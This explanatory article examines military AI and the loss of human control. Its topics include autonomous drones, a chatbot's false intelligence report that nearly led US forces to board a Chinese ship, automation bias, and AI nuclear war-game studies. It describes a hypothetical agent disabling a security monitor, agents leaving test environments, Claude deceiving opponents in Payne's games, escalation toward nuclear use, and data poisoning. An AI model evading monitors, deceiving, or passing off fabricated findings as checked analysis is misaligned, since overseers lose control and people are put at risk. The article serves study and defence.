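# Military AI beyond human control: disrupted command decisions, disinformation and false-flag operations

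## What does it mean for military AI to be beyond human control?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and guide weapons. People still make most of the decisions this software informs, but they often work from more material than anyone could read, and with a few weapons no person makes the final decision. Fears about losing control of such systems tend to concern three outcomes: the software leads commanders into wrong decisions, produces or spreads disinformation, or stages an attack that looks like someone else's work (a false-flag operation).

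In a September 2025 essay, Adam Leong Kok Wey warned of disrupted command decisions, disinformation and false-flag operations together. Leong is a professor of strategic studies at the National Defence University of Malaysia and directs its Centre for Defence and International Security Studies. He wrote the essay after the defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, launched the midterm review of Malaysia's 2019 Defence White Paper on 11 September. It ran in The Diplomat as *Malaysia’s Defense White Paper Midterm Review* (2025) and, with slightly different wording, in Sinar Daily as *AI in the Battlefield*.

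Leong names three threats. Terrorists could use AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure and attack them in volume. Pirates could use it to track, disable and board merchant ships. His boldest claims concern the third threat, AI itself. He writes that it could develop power-seeking behaviour independently and so upset human decision-making and the norms of international governance, though he does not explain how. It could run covert disinformation campaigns worldwide through "an alliance of AI machines". It could also launch false-flag operations that draw countries into war, perhaps nuclear war, and regenerate itself as a global machine power once humanity was gone. He likens the story to the *Terminator* films but insists that the danger is no longer a fantasy. He advises the Malaysian Armed Forces to acquire AI, learn to operate it, and study how adversaries might misuse it and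 how AI itself might endanger the country.

The essay is one scholar's opinion, not the policy of Malaysia's defence ministry, and Sinar Daily printed it with a note that the views are the author's own. The minister's speech was milder, judging by The Star's *Armed Forces must adapt to AI, drone warfare, says Mohamad Khaled* (2025). Mohamed Khaled said AI and related technologies made military decisions faster and more precise, warned of significant risks to national security "if left unmonitored", and concluded that the armed forces must adopt these technologies.

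Leong supports his claim that fantasy has become fact with two anecdotes, but gives no source for either. In one, AI tools noticed that they were talking to each other and switched to computer code. The most likely origin is GibberLink, a demonstration that Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a London hackathon in February 2025. In the video, which spread widely, two voice agents start a conversation in ordinary speech and then switch to a protocol that carries data as sound. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, each agent had a software function and an instruction to call it once the agent had recognised the other party as an AI and the other party had agreed to switch. *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, from the hackathon's host, ElevenLabs, also credits the two developers with introducing the protocol. In it, an ElevenLabs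 employee puts the efficiency gain at 80%.

So the agents did what their makers had told them to do. GibberLink does show that two machines can exchange messages which a person listening in cannot follow, and a military that links agents together would want to log such traffic or forbid it. It is no evidence that the agents had aims of their own. (Leong writes of "a few cases", so he may have had other demonstrations in mind as well.)

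The other anecdote concerns "an AI machine" that threatened its human operator during an argument. Leong gives no name, date or place, so the story as he tells it is not usable as evidence. The machine could have been a chatbot that produced hostile text, a system in a staged laboratory test, or one in real-world use, and each would be evidence of something different.

### The terms

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or options to a human, who makes the decision. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and uses software tools as well as producing text. For example, it might search a database, run a program on what it finds and send the result without asking anyone. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

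That last definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive also sorts weapons by the operator's role. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as a formation of tanks, and software may handle the tracking, timing and final homing. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, software selects the targets while an operator watches and can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A person is usually described as "in the loop" if they must start or approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch the system act and can intervene, though some weapons have nobody in either role after launch.

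Other governments need not accept the American wording. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition close to the Pentagon's. It adds, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed in early September 2026 on a text that describes these weapons and the limits that should apply, but they had not published it by October. Even the American categories overlap. Like many existing weapons, C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets, shells and mortar bombs, can fit more than one definition depending on the mode in which its crew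 runs it, according to Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*.

Describing a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" doesn't establish whether that person makes any difference. Diplomats have long argued over "meaningful human control". A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) criticizes the phrase as vague, contentious and aimed at the wrong parts of the human role, and prefers "mindful" control, meaning deliberate, conscious judgment. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is as open to interpretation as "meaningful human control".

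Military AI is under effective human control when a person with authority understands enough of what the system is doing, has enough time to act on that understanding, and can change or stop the system. This standard can be checked, and any one of its conditions can fail while the others hold. Loss of control is narrower and means that a system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly notice, correct or stop it. A commander can therefore lack effective control of a system even if it has always stayed within its instructions.

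### How control fails

Suppose an officer receives forty proposed targets in an hour, each with a confidence score but without the images or intercepts it is based on, and approves them all. A person was in the loop for every strike but didn't evaluate any of them. A better off switch wouldn't help, because the officer sees no reason to press it. The officer could judge the targets better with fewer proposals to review, access to the underlying evidence, and training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

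Malfunctions and enemy interference call mostly for engineering remedies. If a drone's software recognises fuel tanks by their shape, an enemy who learns this can set out empty tanks as decoys. An officer watching through the drone's camera may see the same false picture, however much time he has. The remedies are trials against an opponent who is trying to fool the system, protection for its data and hardware, and strict limits on where and for how long it may operate. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for all of these, and it requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to break off or seek fresh input from its operator. However, the department defines "failure" very broadly, with causes that include coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and faulty human-machine interaction. This definition groups the overloaded officer with the deceived sensor,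 although they need different treatment.

Leong fears a system that pursues an aim its operators did not set, even though its hardware works and no enemy has interfered. For example, an agent ordered to keep a supply network running might, without being told to, disable a security monitor that keeps interrupting its work. Trials with decoys and jamming would not have caught this, and an attentive officer might learn of it only afterwards, because the agent switched off the monitor that would have raised the alarm. Useful precautions here are narrow permissions, records that the agent cannot alter, and a means of shutting it down that it cannot reach. The case is less fanciful than the *Terminator* comparison suggests. It requires only a task and too much access, not hatred of humans or a plan for world power, and AI companies have already had agents leave their test environments.

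AI can also cause harm while people remain in control of it. The terrorists and pirates Leong describes use AI that does what they want. So would a government that ordered fabricated videos or had an AI agent plant false evidence after a cyberattack. The victims of a disinformation campaign may be unable to tell whether a person ordered it, but the answer matters for prevention, because better supervision of one's own systems does not stop an adversary from deliberately using AI to cause harm.

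### From sensor to order

Before an army can strike a fuel depot, it has to find it. Software merges data from drones, satellites and microphones with reports from people on the ground into one picture. Ukraine uses one such system, Delta, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe in *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare feeds, allied intelligence and reports that civilians submit through a chatbot, and AI helps analyse the live video. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later because everyone further along works from the same picture.

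Somebody must then use this picture to choose targets. US forces mainly do this with the Maven Smart System, software built for intelligence and targeting. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record in March 2026, and Bondar and Mande call it "real software people actually use". They say it does not yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time.

Israel's tools are more disputed. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for people to approve. According to Hindustan Times, the Israel Defense Forces deny using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the press reports are right, both are decision-support systems, and the concern is how well people review the targets before approving them.

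Next a commander chooses a weapon and gives the order. Humans still do most of this step, and it is labour-intensive. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Bondar and Mande expect software to eventually make such decisions across the whole chain, and they want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software as well as the drone it commands. They have a point, because Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only proposes targets can fall outside a rule written with munitions in mind. Others favour a lighter update to the definitions, including Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

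AI is also used once the weapon is in the air. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Their engineers have responded with "last-mile" autonomy, in which a pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds after the radio link is lost. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, and that a human still decides whether to use it. Under the American definitions, a drone guided this way is a semi-autonomous weapon.

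A Russian drone seems to have operated with even less human control on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Near the station, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone hit a wall instead and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people.

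The evidence is physical, but it comes largely from one side of the war. Kramer relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The team found no antennas through which a pilot could have steered, but it found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Because the data was unencrypted, the team could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified types of target. Times reporters photographed the modules in the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. This establishes what hardware the drones carried, but the account of what the software did in the last seconds depends on the Ukrainian reading of the code. Wider coverage has not added a second investigation. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, The Insider's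 *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and the Hindustan Times all relay the Times report.

Bondar, whom Kramer interviewed, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Some headlines made broader claims. The narrower wording matters because QOSHE's *Ukraine’s Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026), a republished column, reports a Ukrainian developer's statement that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test in 2024.

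The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, although it lacked true end-to-end autonomy. In the July paper, Bondar and Mande used that term for a drone that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method, and wrote that nobody had fielded one. The Zaporizhzhia drone did not qualify because people chose the petrol station. The Pentagon's test is less demanding. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", but a general class of objects does not count as such a group. The Russian operators apparently chose a place and a class of object, and software chose the object. A lawyer could still argue that the tanks at one named station are a discrete group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

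The drone is a poor example of a machine with aims of its own, because its software looked for what people had trained it to find. Its operators deliberately gave up control by launching it with no radio link for an enemy to jam or trace back to a pilot. When it was off target beside an apartment building where people were sheltering, the operators had no way to call it off.

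## How can AI mislead a military commander?

A commander can also lose effective control when the information behind an order is false, even if every weapon waits for that order. The clearest case so far comes from the US war with Iran in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes how an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a chatbot's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

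### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list), and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo as nuclear-related. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, which military officials received.

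The officials acted on it. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which seems to reproduce CNN's own sentences, four people said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake about the cargo.

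CNN does not name any of its four sources for the incident, and the other outlets repeat CNN's account without adding witnesses. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". A document could show whether the report was false, but the claim about war is one person's guess about how Beijing would have reacted.

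US forces had boarded ships on this route before. In November 2025 they raided a vessel sailing from China to Iran and seized components for conventional weapons, according to JNS's *US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reports that in April 2026 they seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and that President Trump said it held a gift from China, which Beijing denied. Neither seizure led to fighting between the United States and China, but boarding a Chinese vessel over an accusation about nuclear weapons would have been more serious. The earlier raids may also have made the false claim easier to believe, since an officer who knew that commandos had found weapons parts on one ship from China had less reason to be surprised by a second.

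CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that offers research and document formatting, but adds that nobody has shown it was the tool involved. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that older and cheaper chatbots are especially prone to false results. If the analyst typed intercepts into a public chatbot, that was also a security breach, even if its answer was correct.

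The retellings also differ on what the chatbot and the analyst each did. In most of them, the chatbot combined the public and secret material. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it the combined material, and more experienced analysts later caught the mistake. A summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo. These differences affect the remedy. If the software searched government files by itself, someone needs to examine what it retrieved and what it missed. If the analyst chose the material, an unbalanced selection could have caused the error even with a better chatbot. Report and Israel National News are probably more reliable here because they stay closer to CNN's wording.

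The most useful missing fact is what prompted the closer look. It may have been a review of the evidence that the military does before every boarding, which worked, though very late, or the United States may have been lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious. Officials had to discover the chatbot's role, which suggests that the report did not plainly disclose it.

### How a guess becomes a finding

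A chatbot runs on a language model, which generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on its training and the material it is given. The result is often right because true statements are often likely ones. But the model can also produce an answer that the material doesn't support, which is how it fabricates information (a "hallucination") without anyone intending it. These wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. One of CNN's sources said such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread through the government. That is a reason to look for more cases, but it doesn't show how common they are.

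Cargo lists are easy for a chatbot to misinterpret because many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both uranium enrichment and food packing, and an intercepted message mentions that the buyer once dealt with an Iranian research institute. A careful analyst would write that the pumps could have a nuclear use and that the evidence about the buyer is thin. A chatbot might combine the two facts and state that the ship is carrying pumps for an enrichment plant, although neither source supports that claim. The wording of the analyst's question could make this error more likely, since chatbots tend to accept a question's premise. "What are these items normally used for?" is therefore a better question than "Which of these items are for the nuclear programme?"

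Nobody outside the government knows whether the Chinese ship's cargo was ambiguous in this way, but human analysts have made the same mistake without AI. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the country's intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Intelligence officials at the State Department and specialists at the Energy Department had disputed the centrifuge theory, and the estimate recorded their dissent. The error still supported a case for war, but readers could see from the dissent where to start challenging the claim.

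The second use of AI on the ship report, to reformat the chatbot's answer as a standard intelligence report, may have done as much damage as the first. An answer in a chat window looks provisional, and most people who use chatbots have seen one go wrong. Military officials trust a standard intelligence report because it looks like the work of a trained person who has weighed the sources. The new format removed the most obvious sign that the evidence about the cargo needed checking, without adding any new evidence.

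Standard report formats are supposed to show how uncertain a judgement is. Under the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets US standards for analytic writing, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate what a source reported from their own assumptions. It is not publicly known whether the ship report fell under this directive. A language model can reproduce the standard format, including phrases such as "we assess with moderate confidence", even when no analyst has compared the evidence for and against, and the commander can't tell from the wording whether an analyst did so.

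Once a claim is in a finished report, another analyst's AI tool may find the report while searching the same files and repeat the claim in a new summary. The commander then has two documents that agree, although both rest on the same chatbot answer. Intelligence services knew this problem as circular reporting long before chatbots, but software can search and rewrite files much faster than people can, and it may drop the reference to the first report. An enemy could start the same process by planting false material in the files, a form of data poisoning.

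### Why people accept the answer

Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials also said the technology put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the CNN story, attributes the complaint about speed to older officials, including some who broadly favour military AI. The claim about younger analysts needs some caution, because senior people often find their juniors careless and none of the accounts includes a measurement of the difference.

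Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) measured automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using an experiment with 9,000 adults from representative samples in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. They could then compare people's willingness to follow the advice with what those people knew about AI.

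People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill at a task overestimate their ability. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

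This finding fits the worry about analysts who use chatbots every day without learning how the tools fail. It also suggests that a short introductory course could turn mild distrust into overconfidence unless it includes plenty of practice at catching errors. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had no professional training in identifying aircraft, and no command decisions or lives depended on their answers. The experiment is decent evidence that a little knowledge can increase trust too much, but it doesn't show how often a military analyst will accept a false answer.

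The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path matched the criteria for one. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the air traffic.

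The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, which might overwhelm a crew that paused over each target. But in the 2003 campaign, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very unlikely error could occur somewhere and prove fatal.

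The comparison with a chatbot is limited because Patriot applied fixed rules to radar tracks and could not invent a sentence about cargo. Automation bias was also only part of what went wrong, since identification equipment and procedures failed too. The comparison still holds for the crew's position. They had formal authority to hold fire, but their training, their equipment and time pressure all made them more likely to accept the computer's answer.

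Cargo ships are slow, so nobody had to decide about the Chinese ship in a minute. The time pressure came from the war, and perhaps from the tool, which let one person do in a sitting what might otherwise have taken several people longer. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review targeting decisions derived from AI. This is plausible but not inevitable. If software saves an analyst three hours, a commander can use them for checking, but in wartime he is more likely to use them to get to the next target.

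### What a warning is worth

Even an accurate tool can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a tool detects 95% of the ships that do but wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. The probability that a flagged ship carries them is only about 0.9%, though most people who hear those figures would guess that it is very high.

Counting ships makes the reason easier to see. Among a million ships, 100 carry the components and 999,900 do not. The tool correctly flags 95 of the guilty ships. It also flags 1% of the innocent ones, which is 9,999. So 10,094 ships trigger an alarm and 95 of them deserve it:

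95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9%

Statisticians call the starting rate of one in 10,000 the base rate, and overlooking it base-rate neglect. The tool's error rate is low, but it checks so many innocent ships that it still wrongly flags many of them. Patriot had a similar problem in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it confirms about 90 of the 95 guilty ships and clears all but about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. A ship flagged by both checks then has about a 47% probability of being guilty. But if the second check uses the same data in the same way, it repeats every flag, right or wrong, and the commander learns nothing from it. The table shows two more cases.

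| Evidence against the ship | Guilty ships still flagged | Innocent ships still flagged | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check, same data and same errors | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first tool's false alarms | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Second, fully independent check | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
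| Third, fully independent check | 86 | about 1 | 99% |

The middle row is the worrying one because the ship has failed two checks, yet the probability is still below 2%. So many innocent ships pass through that this happens even when the second check shares only half of the first tool's false alarms.

Genuine checks may share errors without anyone noticing. Two agencies can read the same intercept, and two chatbots with different names can run on the same underlying model. According to Israel National News, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an analyst who checks a commercial chatbot's answer with a government one may be consulting the same model twice. A human reviewer who reads only the AI's summary isn't an independent check either.

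In the real case, unlike this invented example, the analyst did not pick the Chinese ship at random from a million. Special Operations Command Pacific already had intelligence on its manifest, so someone may have had grounds for suspicion. If one ship in 100 of this kind carried nuclear components, an alarm from the same tool would mean about a 49% chance that the ship carried them. A commander therefore needs to know why anyone was looking at the ship, as well as how accurate the tool is. A chatbot's accuracy in answering an open question about a manifest is usually unknown, because nobody has tested it on a few thousand manifests with known contents.

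The certainty a commander needs depends on what they intend to do. A 0.9% chance that the ship is carrying nuclear components is enough to justify photographing it or looking up where it loaded, but nowhere near enough to justify sending an armed boarding party onto a Chinese vessel.

### The case for AI, and how to check it

The same arithmetic supports the use of AI. In the example, the tool narrows a million ships to about 10,000 and misses only five of the 100 guilty ones. No staff of analysts could read a million manifests, so without the tool most of the guilty ships would probably go undetected. Software also doesn't tire or skip pages, and it can search reports in many languages. It might even catch human errors, such as a tonnage in a draft that differs from the figure in its source.

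Officials argue that AI could speed up battlefield decisions as well as routine work, and that the United States must not fall behind China, according to The Indian Express. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel advanced AI tools at all classification levels. One near miss doesn't refute the officials' argument. The relevant comparison is between errors made with AI and errors analysts make without it, and the CNN story has no figures for either.

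The rollout of AI tools has moved faster than the rules for checking their output. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and officials told CNN there was no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire when AI is used in targeting. This is one source's view of practice, and the department does have written policy on targeting and autonomous weapons. But a policy that requires a human to decide won't help much if it doesn't tell that person what to check.

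The most direct check is to trace each important claim to its source. For the Chinese ship, a reviewer would have asked for the line in the manifest, or the intercept, that identified nuclear components, and then read the original. If there was no such line or intercept, the reviewer would have found the claim unsupported before anyone readied a boarding party. The reviewer has to check both that a citation exists and that it supports the claim, because chatbots can invent citations or attach real ones to claims they don't support. With the vacuum pumps, both citations would be genuine, so a reviewer would find the gap in the evidence only by asking whether the sources proved the pumps were for an enrichment plant.

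Marking AI-written text would help the next reader know what sort of error to look for. It would also help other analysts, and the people who maintain their software, avoid counting a repeated AI answer as new evidence. But if nearly every report has had some help from AI, a blanket label will soon be useless, because officers will learn to ignore a label that appears whether AI identified the cargo or only corrected the spelling. The mark should therefore be attached to the specific claim and record which tool produced it, what the analyst asked and what material the tool had.

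Neither measure can establish what is in the hold. That requires separate evidence, such as photographs of the loading, port records or a witness at the dock. Ideally, the second analyst should see the evidence before the chatbot's answer. Asking the analyst "What is this cargo?" gets a more independent opinion than asking "Do you agree that this is nuclear equipment?"

A Patriot crew with a minute to decide has no time to collect separate evidence. For such crews, the checking has to happen beforehand, through realistic tests, tighter criteria for what counts as a threat, and rules on when to hold fire. There is more time to check a report about a cargo ship. Officials found the error in the ship report by closely examining the information they already had, but by then aircraft were in the air. A colleague of the analyst could have made the same check before the report went out.

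## What do AI models and officers do in simulated crises?

An AI system can get every fact right and still give a commander dangerous advice. If it describes a crisis accurately but recommends a nuclear threat when a telephone call would be enough, checking its claims against their sources won't reveal the problem. Researchers look for such tendencies with war games, in which players make decisions for governments or armies in an invented conflict. Language models can now replace the players, which makes it practical to run a game hundreds of times, although the best-known study so far includes only 21 games.

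### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. One country, Alpha, had better technology and more warheads, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

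On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option's severity between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. To simulate accidents, he gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of being replaced with one that was one to three steps more severe, without the opponent learning that this was unintended.

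"Nuclear signalling" started at 125 on this scale, with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". It also included moving tactical weapons (smaller ones meant for military targets) forward or staging a test explosion. At least one side signalled in every game, and both did in 95% of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses this figure but describes the signalling as threatening nuclear strikes, which is too strong for its lowest level. The title of Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* fits a separate finding, that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in also 95% of games. Live Science also notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

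| Outcome | Level on Payne's scale | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides signal | 125 or above | 20 of 21 games |
| At least one side uses tactical weapons | 450 or above | 20 of 21 games |
| At least one side threatens a strategic strike, for example on major cities | 850 or above | 16 of 21 games |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 3 times |

The count of 20 games with tactical nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it appears to include every action at 450 or above, and two of the options above 450 are threats. Claude once justified a strategic threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". According to Payne, a side made such a threat three times before anyone had used a weapon. In the one game that stayed well below nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory.

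Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen something less extreme (a final warning in one game, several tactical strikes in the other) and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war. In a few footnotes, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, which contradicts his main text.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and in those its median peak escalation level was 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline the median was 900, and it won six of eight games against the other models, compared with none of four without a deadline. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, though he admits that nobody outside the company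 can prove this. Anyone testing a model for a defence ministry should therefore vary the time pressure.

But the deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than timing. In one, the player read that an enemy nuclear attack might be hours away and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, the leaders faced overthrow, followed by prison or execution. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of text like this.

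### What the rules rewarded

The scoring also encouraged escalation. After each turn, the software gave territory to the side that had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity. A country that responded to a full-scale conventional assault (80) by returning to its starting line (0) lost territory, while one that responded with a tactical nuclear strike (450) gained a lot. A large enough territorial lead won the game outright.

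Payne wanted threats to count for less than use, so the software scored a strategic threat as an ordinary nuclear threat (350) until one side had reached 450 by using a weapon. This had the awkward side effect of making a player's largest threats worth more after that point. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but players lost no points for civilian deaths. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win.

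Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action any model took, returning to the starting line, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". It is a little alarming, but under these rules conceding meant giving up territory, and the scenario texts warned of collapsing alliances and national ruin, so a human playing to win might have avoided those options too.

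Payne also reports that the models deceived each other without instructions to do so. At low levels of severity, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At severity levels from 200 to 500, it did something more severe than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust its announcements at low levels would have been misled more often at these higher levels. Claude gave its announcement and its action separately, which made deception easy, but it had no instructions to be honest about small actions and misleading about large ones.

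*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports different behaviour in another game. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but staged some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one country, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

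League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, which is full of deterrence theory and has comparatively little about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that their new test can't settle the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differs from Payne's in both its goals and its free moves.

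Payne's results suggest that the rules only partly explain the escalation. In the same alliance scenario and with the same scoring, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling. Most likely, the rules rewarded escalation and the models differed in how readily they responded to that reward.

League and Dawson propose a test that could separate the causes. It would run a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model in one scenario, varying whether the player has a menu and whether the game sets the player's goal. Repeating Payne's games would achieve less. His result of 20 out of 21 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 76% to nearly 100%, if each game counts as an independent trial. A thousand more games would narrow this range but wouldn't show whether the scoring or the model was responsible.

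### The 2024 studies and what has changed

The worry about escalation dates largely from 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had language models of the time, such as GPT-4, run eight imaginary countries and choose moves from a list. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested escalated in some form, although peaceful options were available. Arms races developed quickly even when the game started from neutral conditions.

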